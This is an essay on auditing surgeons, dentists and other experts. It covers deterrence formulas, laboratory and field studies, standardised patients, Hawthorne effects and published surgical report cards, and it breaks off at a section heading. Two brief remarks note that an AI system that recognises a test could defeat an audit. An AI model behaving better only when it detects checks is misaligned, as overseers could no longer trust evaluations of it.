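A supervisor learns more from each operation by watching it than by counting deaths, but few hospitals could spare a second surgeon to watch every operation. Many could spare someone to check 50 in every 1,000. This is an audit if the check is close and the checker can judge the work. An audit can justify relying on the surgeon for the other 950 operations because it measures her work and gives her a reason to do all of it properly.

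The hospital needs a random sample to measure the work. If a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen operations and finds that all were necessary, the rule of three puts the share of unnecessary operations below about 1 per cent. This holds whether the surgeons did 3,000 or 300,000 operations, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size. A patient whose operation nobody reviewed can take some comfort from the result, because her operation was as likely as any other to be in the sample.

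An audit comes too late for a patient who has had an unnecessary operation, but surgeons who expect audits may recommend fewer such operations.

### How often to check

Suppose a surgeon gains g by recommending an operation that the patient doesn't need. An auditor checks a share p of her cases at random, recognises an unnecessary operation with probability d, and then imposes a penalty F, which might be a fine, damages or a lost licence. Cheating costs the surgeon pdF on average, so it doesn't pay if pdF is at least g. The auditor therefore has to check at a rate of

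p ≥ g / (dF).

If g is 500, d is 0.5 and the penalty F is 20,000, the auditor has to check 5 per cent of cases to deter the surgeon. If F can be no more than 2,000, the auditor has to check 50 per cent. With a penalty below 1,000, even checking every case would not deter her, because she would escape half the time. Making her hand back the 500 as well as pay the penalty helps most when the penalty is small. With F at 2,000, it cuts the share of cases the auditor has to check from 50 to 40 per cent.

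In *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good Under Limited Liability*, Bester and Ouyang (2018) study the extreme case in which the client can't impose any penalty payment or see which treatment the expert gave. They find that even the best contract leads to too much undertreatment, although the client can still pay more for a success than for a failure.

Auditors also condemn honest work by mistake. If this happens with probability f, honest surgeons pay penalties too, so d − f replaces d in the formula. If f is 0.1, the 5 per cent rises to 6.25 per cent, and an honest surgeon loses an average of 125 per operation to wrongful penalties, a quarter of what a cheat gains. She might reasonably respond by refusing borderline cases.

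Checking a small share of cases works much better against habitual cheats than occasional ones. Suppose an auditor checks 5 per cent of cases and recognises half of the unnecessary operations among them. A surgeon who does 100 unnecessary operations has a 92 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but one who does five has a 12 per cent chance.

### A laboratory test

*Monitoring institutions in health care markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which students played physicians and patients for 16 rounds. Each patient was equally likely to have a major or a minor problem, and only the physician knew which. Major treatment cost the physician 6 and sold for 8, while minor treatment cost 2 and sold for 3.

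A physician who gave the minor treatment for a major problem but charged for the major treatment earned 6 instead of 2, a gain of 4. If a check exposed this, the physician paid the patient 10 in compensation and 1 for the check, a penalty of 11. Checks in the main versions never missed anything, so the condition requires a checking rate of 4/11, or about 36 per cent. Overcharging a patient with a minor problem gained 5 and risked a penalty of 6, so deterring it should take a rate of about 83 per cent.

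| Checks | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 91% |
| Random, 10% of cases | 41% | 84% |
| Random, 35% of cases | 16% | 73% |
| Random, 65% of cases | 12% | 46% |
| When the patient asks | 9% | 62% |
| When the patient asks, at three times the cost | 6% | 54% |
| When the patient asks, missing a fifth of cheating | 11% | 53% |

Checking 10 per cent of cases achieved nothing. Checking 35 per cent, just under the threshold, cut undertreatment by more than half, and checking 65 per cent roughly halved overcharging, although the formula predicts no effect. Angerer and colleagues suggest that risk aversion could explain some of the departures from their predictions. Some of the students also seem to have disliked cheating, since 60 per cent of major problems were treated correctly even without checks. The formula gives the rate of checking at which a purely selfish expert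 would stop cheating, and real experts may stop at a lower rate.

In another version, the computer checked 10 per cent of cases but nobody told the players the rate. Their median guess at the start was about 50 per cent, and physicians undertreated 22 per cent of major problems in the first eight rounds. By the final round the median guess had fallen to 11 per cent, and undertreatment in the last eight rounds was 39 per cent, about the same as with no checks. So an auditor can't rely for long on experts overestimating the rate. If the auditor selects cases at random, though, experts can't learn to predict which ones will be checked.

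Physicians behaved better when patients could request a check, even an expensive one. But patients paid for the check only if it showed that the physician had behaved properly. Undertreated patients could see that they had lost money, and when checks were cheap they always requested one. The knee patient may never suspect anything, which puts her in a harder position. Angerer and colleagues partly addressed this with a version in which patients had to decide whether to request a check before they learned their outcome. Those patients requested one 68 per cent of the time, and undertreatment was again 9 per cent.

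The expensive checks also cost most of what they gained. The two sides together earned 67 per cent of the maximum, compared with 81 per cent with cheap checks and 63 per cent with none.

Other experiments that Angerer and colleagues describe suggest that the penalty matters as well as the audit rate. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues asked participants to report birth weights as if they were neonatologists, and paid them more for lower weights. False reporting fell from nearly three-quarters of decisions to about half when participants faced a 10 per cent chance of an audit and would lose everything except the fee for turning up if caught. In a Dutch field experiment by Lindeboom and colleagues, changing how often auditors checked applications for home and nursing care had no significant effect, possibly because there were no direct sanctions.

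In Germany, reviewers check roughly 5 to 15 per cent of hospital inpatient cases. At a rate of 10 per cent, deterring cheating would take a penalty ten times the gain, even with a perfect auditor. In the Innsbruck laboratory experiment, the penalty for undertreatment was less than three times the gain. The participants were students playing for money, and the checker always knew the right answer, so the experiment's exact percentages shouldn't guide hospital policy.

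### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes. An audit can still find them and show what training the surgeon needs, but it then relies on measurement alone, so it has to sample enough of her work.

Deterrence also fails if the expert can predict the checks. If reviewers look only at weekday operations, weekend operations are never checked. The Michigan surgeons who chose which video to submit could have defeated an audit completely, and an AI system that recognises a test could do the same. Experts may also cheat more in the parts of their work that the audit can't verify. In the birth-weight experiment, auditing increased false reports of a kind auditors could not detect.

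Finally, the auditor must be able to recognise bad work and willing to report it. A reviewer who reads only the surgeon's notes will miss many unnecessary operations, because the surgeon decided what to write down. An auditor may also be captured, coming to serve the people she is supposed to check. If she ignores half of the cheating she notices, the hospital needs twice as many checks to deter cheating equally well.

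### Designing an audit

Whoever commissions an audit first has to decide which cases to sample. Suppose an insurer pays for 10,000 knee operations and can review 500. Of the 10,000 operations, 1,000 have bills that look suspicious, and 10 per cent of those are unnecessary, compared with 2 per cent of the other 9,000. A random sample of 500 operations would include about 14 unnecessary ones, while a sample of 500 drawn only from those with suspicious bills would include about 50.

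Targeting finds more unnecessary operations per case reviewed, but 180 of them are among the ordinary-looking bills and only 100 among the suspicious ones. A surgeon who learned to write ordinary-looking bills would escape review. If the insurer reviewed 300 suspicious cases and 200 of the others at random, it would still find about 34 unnecessary operations and would learn something about both groups. To estimate the overall rate, it would have to weight the results, because 34 out of 500 is 6.8 per cent and the true rate is 2.8 per cent. Deterrence in the larger group would still be weak, because only 200 of its 9,000 cases, or 2.2 per cent, would be checked. With the earlier values of g and d, the penalty would have to be 45,000 to deter surgeons there.

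The next choice is whether to announce the checks. An announced check, like an examination, shows what an expert can do when someone is watching, so a hospital needs undisclosed checks to see what she does for ordinary patients. If it also wants to deter poor work, it should tell its surgeons that undisclosed checks take place but not when.

The auditor can examine either the outcome or the process, meaning what the expert did and why. Outcomes matter more to the patient, but they are noisy and may come late, whereas every case has a process to examine. However, the auditor may measure the wrong part of the process. *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2016) found that private providers in rural India completed more of the items on a checklist of questions and examinations than public providers did, but recommended correct treatment no more often.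 An audit that counted completed items would have rated the private providers higher without helping patients find correct treatment.

The last choice is between an internal and an outside auditor. A colleague from the same hospital knows the equipment and the patients, and can ask about anything missing from the notes. But she may share the surgeon's training, friends and income. A surgeon from a distant hospital who reviews anonymous files has less reason to be lenient, though she may misjudge a case because she lacks context. An auditor employed by an insurer has a different bias, because her employer saves money when she finds overtreatment and usually gains nothing when she finds undertreatment. The outside surgeon seems the best of the three for judging whether operations were necessary, provided her pay doesn't depend on what she finds.

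### Sending a patient whose case is known

Auditors who study real patients often don't know what the right treatment would have been. *Simulated patients and their reality* describes how this held back research on medical care in India. If a doctor had missed the diagnosis, researchers had nothing to compare the treatment with, and medical records were often missing.

One way to check providers' work is to test them with a case the researchers have written. The researchers recruit local people as standardised patients and train them to present the same case to many providers, who don't know which patients are real. Because the researchers wrote the case, they know the right answer in advance. They also don't have to adjust for differences between patients, since every provider sees the same case. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues,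 2019) sets out how to design such studies.

In April 2014, Das, Kwan and colleagues used the method to test care for tuberculosis in India. According to *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, their standardised patients made 250 visits to providers who ranged from qualified doctors to people with little or no training. The average consultation lasted six minutes, and providers completed 35 per cent of the essential questions and examinations. They managed the case correctly in 52 visits, or 21 per cent. In follow-up surveys covering 232 of the visits, providers had detected only 11 of the standardised patients.

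The researchers also gave providers written cases. Providers followed the standards for tuberculosis care much more closely in their answers than in practice, so a written exam would have made them look much better than they were. Credentials were still informative, because qualified doctors' odds of managing a case correctly were about 2.4 times those of other providers.

More than one study has found poor results. *The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from standardised patients in several places and found that providers handled fewer than half of the cases correctly, even on a generous definition of "correctly". *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) draws on 3,086 visits in India, China, South Africa and Kenya, so the method works on a large scale.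 The rates may not apply in other places. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* sampled private providers in two cities and warns against applying its results outside urban India.

Visits of this kind can also help to distinguish ignorance from a lack of effort. In the rural study by Das and colleagues, doctors who had both a public and a private practice did better on every measure of quality in their private clinics. A doctor presumably knows the same medicine in both places, so ignorance can't explain the worse care she gives her public patients.

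Motive is harder to identify. For her thesis, King (2023) analysed 909 visits to 227 private facilities in Tanzania and found unnecessary care in 81 per cent of them. For-profit facilities were not clearly worse than non-profit ones, but the uncertainty was wide, ranging from somewhat lower odds of unnecessary care to twice the odds. A better test changes the doctor's incentive and keeps the illness the same. Lu (2014) did this in Chinese hospitals by varying whether the patient had insurance and where the patient planned to buy the medicine. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only if they stood to receive a kickback.

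Standardised patients can portray only some illnesses. In an interview with NextBillion, Jishnu Das said that his team chose cases that were important in India, that actors could mimic, and that had established treatment guidelines and required no invasive examination. Unstable angina, asthma, and dysentery in a child supposedly asleep at home qualified, but a high fever did not. An actor cannot have an unnecessary knee operation for research, so a study of knee surgeons could check only what they recommend.

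### Dentists and garages

The same limit applied when a man in his twenties visited 180 dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich in 2016. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, chose the dentists at random from a list of 865. The man had slight decay between two teeth, but it had not gone beyond the enamel, and Swiss guidelines advise against filling a tooth at that stage. He showed every dentist the same X-ray and asked for advice.

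Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 per cent, recommended at least one filling. Together they named at least 13 different teeth, and their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs. The dentists who recommended fillings could offer a first appointment within about six working days on average, compared with ten for the others. That fits the theory that dentists with spare time recommend treatment to fill it, though dentists with short waits may differ in other ways.

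Gottschalk and colleagues also varied the patient's clothes. On visits where he asked only for a check-up, 38 per cent of dentists recommended a filling when he dressed as a student and 20 per cent when he wore an expensive suit. Each rate comes from only 45 visits, but the X-ray was the same, so differences in how well dentists read it shouldn't produce this pattern.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) goes too far in counting all 50 recommendations as fraudulent. The reference dentists thought there was hardly any room for error in the diagnosis, but a dentist who only wanted to sell a filling would presumably have chosen a tooth with visible decay. The long list of teeth suggests that at least some of the dentists were careless or mistaken. Checking advice against a known right answer can show that it was wrong, but further evidence is needed to show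 why.

The patient also visited each dentist only once, so the study can't show which dentists to avoid. Perhaps 28 per cent of dentists always recommend fillings to patients like this one, in which case the same 50 would have recommended a filling again on a second visit. Or perhaps every dentist does so 28 per cent of the time, in which case only about 14 of those 50 would have. The study also didn't measure undertreatment, because leaving a patient with a real need untreated would have been unethical.

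Researchers can be less careful with a car than with a patient. Schneider (2012) made undercover visits to garages, and Bester and Ouyang quote his finding that mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs on 33 per cent of visits and seriously undertreated the car on 75 per cent. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Both figures for unnecessary repairs could be right, since one is a share of visits and the other a share of repairs. A study of unnecessary work alone would have missed undertreatment, the more common failure, and the dentist study may have missed it too.

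In all these visits, the patient was a stranger. A dentist who has treated a family for 20 years may have more reason to be honest with them, or less, having learned that they never ask questions. Undisclosed visits are good evidence of how experts treat a new client with a standard problem, but weaker evidence of how they treat long-standing clients or complicated illnesses.

### Checking the final auditor

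An auditor is another expert whose work the client may be unable to judge. Checking her work matters most when she reports that nothing is wrong. If she says that a surgeon operated on the wrong knee, others can look at the scar, but if she reports finding no problems in 500 files, nobody can tell from her report whether she read them.

The hospital can estimate how often the auditor catches unnecessary operations by planting files with known answers among the real ones. Suppose it plants 50 files that describe clearly unnecessary operations, and she catches 40. Her detection rate is then about 80 per cent, although with so few files it could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to nine-tenths. If she also flags 4 per cent of the real files and never raises a false alarm, the true rate of unnecessary operations is about 5 per cent. To test for false alarms, the hospital would also have to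 plant files that describe clearly necessary operations.

The deterrence condition also applies to auditors. If skipping a file saves the auditor 50 and one file in 50 is a planted bad one, the penalty for missing a planted file has to be at least 2,500. But a captured auditor might catch every planted file and still pass her friend's bad work. To prevent this, the hospital should hide the surgeons' names and assign files to auditors at random.

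Where nobody can write convincing test files, two auditors can review the same cases separately. Suppose one finds 30 unnecessary operations, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first auditor caught 18 of the second's 24, which suggests that she catches about three-quarters of all such operations. If her 30 are three-quarters of the total, there are about 40. The two lists cover 36 different operations, so both auditors probably missed about four. This estimate assumes that their errors are independent. If they trained together and find the same operations hard to judge, they will have missed more than four.

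Each further layer of checking can be much smaller than the one below it. Ten thousand operations might need 500 audits, and those audits might need 25 reviews by an expensive outside panel. But eventually someone has to supply answers that don't depend on another auditor's opinion. Gottschalk and colleagues had four reference dentists examine their patient, and all four independently said that he needed no filling. An X-ray after the study showed that the decay had not advanced. In the Indian tuberculosis study, the standardised patients were the checkers, and the researchers compared what the patients remembered with audio recordings. The correlation was 0.63, so the patients may have misremembered a good deal.

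A hospital could write test files about knee patients who obviously need surgery and patients who obviously don't. A file about a borderline knee would be harder to write, because the reference surgeons might disagree about whether to operate. An auditor's success with the clear cases is therefore weak evidence of how well she judges the borderline ones, where a surgeon's fee may have the most influence on the decision.

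## How being checked changes what experts do

A hospital that audits 50 of a surgeon's 1,000 operations hopes she will do all 1,000 properly. But she may do better only while someone is watching, concentrate on what the auditor measures, or turn away patients who could worsen her results. The hospital's figures would then make its care look better than it is.

### Better work while someone watches

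*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) examines how doctors in the Arusha region of Tanzania changed their care when doctors from a research team sat in on their ordinary consultations. The researchers interviewed patients, including some seen before the team arrived, about what the doctor had asked and examined. Quality on this measure was steady until the observer came in, then jumped by 13 percentage points. It fell steadily afterwards and was close to its old level between the 10th and 15th consultations, although the team was still there.

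The Center for Global Development reports that quality did not change significantly among unobserved doctors, so conditions at the clinic that day probably do not fully explain the jump among observed doctors. But the interviews covered only 12 observed doctors, and they measured the questions doctors asked and the examinations they did, which poorly predicted correct treatment in rural India.

Researchers call a change in behavior caused by being observed a Hawthorne effect, and usually treat it as a nuisance. Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, used it to measure doctors' performance. A doctor's work just after an observer arrives shows what she can do with her training, equipment and patients, and her later work shows what she normally does. The average doctor normally completed about half of the recommended questions and examinations, and about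 10 percentage points more when the observer first arrived.

In some organisations the doctors hardly changed when a visiting colleague observed them, and Leonard and Masatu take this to mean that they were already working near their best. But a doctor who didn't care what the colleague thought wouldn't change either, so a lack of improvement is reassuring only if the doctor's usual care is good.

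Most doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the observer arrived. Doctors in one organisation ordered fewer, then gradually ordered more as the visit went on. That organisation was already suspected of giving patients services they didn't need, and its doctors seem to have known which tests a colleague would question. This is unusually good evidence about motive, because doctors who had honestly misjudged when to test shouldn't order fewer tests just because another doctor is watching.

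An auditor can partly allow for the effect of being watched by staying longer. Suppose a doctor normally completes 50 per cent of the checklist, and an observer's arrival adds 10 percentage points that fade evenly over 12 consultations. An observer who watches five consultations will record about 58 per cent. One who watches 30 and discards the first 15 will record 50 per cent.

But the observers in Tanzania gave no feedback and had no power over the doctors. A doctor whose observer could end her contract might keep up the performance all day. Undisclosed checks avoid this problem unless the expert recognises them, which can happen with AI systems too. Supervisors also have to look at the work. One frequently supervised doctor said that his supervisor typically stayed in an air-conditioned car with the engine running and had the logbooks brought out to sign.

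### Measured work and unmeasured work

An observer in the room can see most of what a doctor does, but many audits record it only as a few figures. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed how rewarding the measurable part of a job can damage the rest of it.

Suppose the knee surgeon has ten hours a week to divide between aftercare, which lowers her complication rate, and assessing which patients need surgery, which nobody measures. Patients gain 10√*a* from *a* hours of aftercare and 10√*b* from *b* hours of assessment, so the first few hours of each help most. A surgeon who cares only about her patients will spend five hours on each, and they will gain about 45 in total.

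The hospital then starts rewarding low complication rates, and the reward is worth r to her for each hour of aftercare. She moves time into aftercare until another hour there, with its reward, is worth no more to her than another hour of assessment:

5/√a + r = 5/√b.

If r is 3.33, she spends nine hours on aftercare and one on assessment. The gain from aftercare rises from 22 to 30, but the gain from assessment falls from 22 to 10. The hospital sees an improvement of about a third, although the total gain to patients falls by about a tenth.

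People may also work longer for a reward, which is often why employers offer one. In this example, the surgeon would have to add about three hours of aftercare a week for her patients to be as well off as they were at the start.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards for competing tasks should be. Sometimes a flat salary is best. Another solution is to divide the job. If one doctor decides who needs surgery and another operates, the hospital can judge the surgeon on complications without tempting anyone to neglect assessment. Their argument depends on the tasks competing for the surgeon's time or energy. If careful assessment also prevented complications, rewarding a low complication rate would encourage some careful assessment too.

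### Turning away the sickest patients

Publishing the death rate among a surgeon's patients can work like a reward because it affects her reputation, even if it doesn't affect her pay. She can improve the figure by operating better or by choosing healthier patients.

Suppose 1,000 people need heart surgery, of whom 200 are very ill. Surgery kills 2 per cent of the healthier patients and 10 per cent of the very ill, but without it the death rate in each group would double. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 people die and the published death rate, which counts only patients who had surgery, is 3.6 per cent. If they refuse the very ill, the published rate falls to 2 per cent, but 56 people die.

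Risk adjustment should make it pointless for surgeons to refuse very ill patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why it may not. A surgeon can see signs of frailty that the database doesn't record. A mediocre surgeon who treats only healthy patients is hard to tell from a good one, since healthy patients do well with almost any surgeon. And even after a fair adjustment, results still depend a lot on luck, especially with very ill patients. A few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals improve it only slightly.

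New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Several early studies found large improvements in New York, but they looked only at patients who had the operation, so they would have counted the 56 deaths in the example as an improvement.

Dranove and colleagues instead studied elderly patients across the United States who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, including those who did not have surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about which of these patients to admit. The researchers compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

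After publication, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4 to 5 per cent less ill before surgery, judged by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all the extra ones went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before, and they had fewer angioplasties (a less invasive way to open a blocked artery).

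The sicker patients' rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to that of healthier patients, from a base of 9.4 per cent. It is less clear whether more of them died, because one version of the analysis found about eight more deaths per 1,000 sicker patients and the other found no significant change.

Teaching hospitals began to treat sicker heart attack patients, which suggests that publishing the report cards helped some patients find more suitable hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

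Only two states published report cards, so some other change in their heart care could explain part of this. But the researchers still found harm to sicker patients when they compared the two states with only three nearby ones. In a survey they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. The evidence that publication changed who got surgery seems fairly strong, because the patient records, the surgeons' own accounts and the comparison with other states all support the same conclusion.

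### Naming surgeons in England

English bowel cancer surgeons had the same opportunity to avoid risky patients after the NHS began publishing their results in June 2013. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covers 111,431 people diagnosed with bowel cancer over four years, including those who never had surgery. The share who had a major operation was 63.3 per cent before publication and 63.2 per cent after. Among those who had planned surgery, the average predicted risk of dying within 90 days stayed at 2.7 per cent.

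The researchers also checked whether surgeons were gaming the figures. A surgeon could keep a risky operation out of the published figures by recording it as urgent, or make a death look less surprising by exaggerating how ill the patient had been. The share of operations recorded as urgent or emergency barely changed, from 15.5 to 15.6 per cent, and the recorded fitness of patients didn't change significantly.

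Meanwhile, the death rate within 90 days of planned surgery fell from 2.8 to 2.1 per cent, which meant about 180 fewer deaths than at the old rate. It was already falling, but it fell faster after publication.

Publication may not have caused this. The NHS introduced it everywhere in England at once, which left no region for comparison, so anything else that made planned surgery safer around 2013 would have produced the same pattern. Vallance and colleagues mention programmes that speed recovery, and exercise tests that identify patients who need closer care. The death rate after urgent and emergency operations, which the published figures left out, stayed at about 15 per cent. Publication could explain why only planned surgery became safer, but so could these other improvements, which also mainly help patients whose surgery is planned.

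Publication itself may have prompted hospitals to make some of the improvements. Vallance and colleagues suggest a Hawthorne effect on the whole surgical team. If they are right, the Tanzanian results are a reason to ask how long the effect lasted, but the English data end less than two years after publication began.

The share of planned operations on patients whose cancer had spread did fall, as critics had feared, from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent. But surgeons in the United States and elsewhere in Europe were also operating on fewer such patients, so the English fall was probably part of a wider change in practice.

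English bowel surgeons apparently behaved better than American heart surgeons because they had less room to manipulate the data. Audit staff entered the clinical details, and data on deaths came from national records. The surgeons' association also recommended that the anaesthetist, not the surgeon, grade each patient's fitness before the operation. In New York, by contrast, one study attributed about 40 per cent of the fall in adjusted deaths after bypass surgery to changes in how hospitals recorded patients' risks.

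English surgeons may also have had more confidence in the figures. According to *Thirty years of the Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland*, their association insisted on keeping control of the data when they were released, to make sure the figures were accurate. Surgeons also had less to fear, since most did too few operations for a poor record to stand out. Refusing a bypass is probably also easier to justify than leaving in a bowel tumour that a surgeon could remove, because the bypass patient can have angioplasty or drugs instead.

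The type of surgery can't be the whole explanation, though. Vallance and colleagues cite research suggesting that the average predicted risk of British heart surgery patients rose after publication. American surgeons may have more to lose, because they compete for referrals and often earn more when they get them.

Dranove and colleagues could compare states that published results with states that did not, but Vallance and colleagues had no such comparison. Their predicted risks also would not show whether surgeons avoided patients for reasons the database doesn't record, though if many surgeons had done this, fewer patients would probably have had surgery. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a recent review of heart and chest surgery, found modest improvements in some outcomes and signs that surgeons avoid risky patients. It did not formally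 assess the quality of the studies it reviewed, so it doesn't settle how common either effect is.

### Reasons the public can follow

Surgeons show their results when their death rates are published. Many institutions also ask experts to explain their decisions to people outside the field. O'Neill argued in her Reith Lectures that this can encourage dishonesty, because people who know everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". For example, employers write bland, uninformative references.

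O'Neill's expert still does what she thinks best but invents a more presentable reason for the file. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that public scrutiny can do further damage by changing what the expert does. Many of her reasons make sense only to people with her training, and some are perceptions she can't put into words. A skilled paediatrician, for instance, can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention. An expert who has to justify her decisions to non-experts will be under pressure to act only on reasons they can follow, and will lose some of the benefit of her skill.

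How much oversight changes an expert's decisions depends on how closely the overseers can check them. If they rely on her own paperwork, she can invent reasons, but if they can check for themselves, she has to limit herself to decisions she can defend in their terms, and she may eventually adopt their measure as her own goal.

Nguyen's example is the National Endowment for the Arts, a US funding agency that Congress criticised for backing plays with poor ticket sales. The agency could rule out plays that would sell very badly and use its own judgement to choose among the rest, or it could start choosing plays for their sales. Nguyen cites research suggesting that American law schools did something like the latter. Administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal.

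Most of Nguyen's detailed cases come from universities, charities and government agencies. They are good evidence that public measures can change what experts aim for, but weaker evidence that the experts' own judgement was better, because showing that would require a good independent measure of success.

Judgement that nobody can inspect can also hide bias and fraud. The surgeon Ian Paterson could have defended each of his needless breast operations as clinical judgement. Making every surgeon write down reasons that a layperson could check would have annoyed his honest colleagues and taken away some of their freedom, but it might have stopped him years earlier.

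Nguyen accepts this. He says that experts' unexplained judgements can reflect bias and corruption as well as expertise, and that outsiders have great difficulty telling them apart. He calls transparency "rough medicine" and thinks close scrutiny is most justified when the stakes are high and corruption is likely, but he doesn't think any solution is free of drawbacks.

The strength of Nguyen's argument may depend on how the expert acquired her intuition. One of his examples is a surgeon's feel for which cutting angles are dangerous. She can learn this quickly because she often sees at once when a cut goes wrong. Her feel for which knees need surgery has had much less correction, because she never sees how the same patients would have done without it. His argument therefore seems stronger for how she operates than for whether she should operate, and her fee is more likely to influence the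 decision to operate.

Nguyen also makes an exception for the patient's own values. Asking the surgeon to explain in plain terms how she weighed risk against pain does little to limit her use of her expertise.

### Whether control destroys good will

Checking could also make experts care less about doing good work. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with students. One player had 120 points and could give some to another, who received two points for every point given. Beforehand, the recipient chose whether to impose a minimum gift, which was 10 points in one version.

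Givers who were required to hand over at least 10 points gave about a quarter less on average than those left free to choose. Many took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A recipient who expected selfishness would impose it anyway, because selfish givers would hand over 10 points if forced and nothing otherwise. When the minimum was 20 points, the loss from imposing it nearly disappeared, because the minimum itself secured more.

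Later experiments suggest that control backfires less often than this result implies. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment and again found that control reduced good will, but usually not by enough to make it counterproductive. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that people resented control less when it did not single them out, or when it protected something the controller already owned. If surgeons react similarly, a hospital that audits all its surgeons at random will cause less resentment than one that audits only a surgeon the managers dislike.

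Evidence from Tanzania is more relevant to hospital audits than an experiment on minimum gifts between students. In *Generosity and Prosocial Behavior in Healthcare Provision*, Brock, Lange and Leonard (2016) measured how generous clinicians were in a laboratory game and then assessed their ordinary work. The generous clinicians gave 8 per cent better care, so some clinicians do seem to have good will that clumsy checking could destroy. But the Center for Global Development describes a small field experiment by the same researchers in which the average health worker tried significantly harder under a colleague's scrutiny. A hostile inspector with the power to punish might have a different effect from a colleague who had come to observe.

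### Who should see what

Other surgeons should see the detailed evidence, such as scans, case notes, videos and the reasons for operating. They can follow reasons that a layperson can't, so a surgeon loses less by explaining herself to them. As with auditors, some of these reviewers should come from other hospitals and have no financial interest in the operation.

Regulators should see each surgeon's results by name, along with records of every patient referred to her, including those she turned away. Otherwise a surgeon who avoids very ill patients will look safer than one who treats them. After a run of deaths, regulators can review the cases before anyone's reputation suffers.

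The public probably needs less detail about individual surgeons. *Professional autonomy and surveillance* cites evidence that patients generally don't use published performance data to make decisions, so naming surgeons may work mainly by changing how they behave. A hospital could instead publish results for each surgical team, how its surgeons earn their money, and what its audits found. The English results give little reason to stop naming bowel surgeons there. But given what happened in New York, a health system with poor risk data and strong competition for patients should be wary of copying the English policy.

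Keeping surgeons' names from the public works only if the people who can see them act, and in Bristol they took years to do so. Regulators should therefore publish how many alarms they received, how quickly they investigated each one and what they did about it. If they repeatedly fail to act, publishing surgeons' names may be worth the risk that some surgeons will turn away very ill patients.

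## Giving the expert reasons to act for the client

Patients expect a surgeon to tell them when an operation would not help, but they don't expect a car dealer to talk them out of a purchase. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1963) traced this difference to patients' difficulty in judging the care they buy. Competition restrains sellers when customers can recognise a bad product, but patients often can't. Arrow argued that professional norms partly make up for this. The medical profession expected its members not to advertise or compete openly on price, and to give advice without regard to what they would earn from it.

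A norm like this can influence work that no auditor will ever see. But it does little to restrain a surgeon who doesn't share it, and parts of it serve the profession's own interests, since patients who see no advertised prices will struggle to find a cheaper surgeon. Economists have therefore asked how far payment and law could make even a purely selfish expert give honest advice.

### A market with two problems and two treatments

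Darby and Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer combined much of the later theory in a single model in 2006. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses a simple version of that model. As in the laboratory experiment on audits, only the seller knows whether a customer's problem is minor or major, and the minor treatment costs her 2 and the major one 6. The major treatment solves either problem, but the minor treatment solves only a minor one.

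The seller can cheat by undertreating, overtreating, or overcharging, which here means giving the minor treatment and billing for the major one. Under liability, she has to give a treatment that solves the problem, so she can't undertreat. Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment he received, though not whether he needed it, so the seller can't bill for a treatment she didn't give. The knee patient has verifiability because she can look at the scar.

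Neither rule forbids overtreatment, but the right prices can remove the reason for it. Suppose verifiability holds, and the seller charges 5 for a minor treatment that costs her 2 and 9 for a major one that costs her 6. She keeps 3 either way, so she gains nothing from a false diagnosis. If she charges 12 for the major treatment, she keeps 6 and gains an extra 3 each time she tells a customer that a minor problem is major. If she charges only 7, she keeps 1 and has a reason to undertreat. The mark-up (price minus cost) therefore has to be the same amount of money on both treatments, even though here that is 60 per cent of the lower price and 33 per cent of the higher one.

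Equal mark-ups are hard to set for operations because the cost of an operation includes the surgeon's time. A busy surgeon who spends an afternoon operating gives up seeing other patients, while one with an empty diary gives up almost nothing. Fees that make the busy surgeon indifferent to whether she operates will therefore tempt the idle one to operate. This may be why the Zurich dentists with shorter waiting times were the ones who recommended fillings.

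In theory, sellers should choose equal mark-ups even if no regulator requires them. Customers who can see both prices can work out whether a seller has a reason to cheat, and will pay more to a seller who doesn't. The model therefore implies that verifiability should work as well as liability.

### What happened when students played the market

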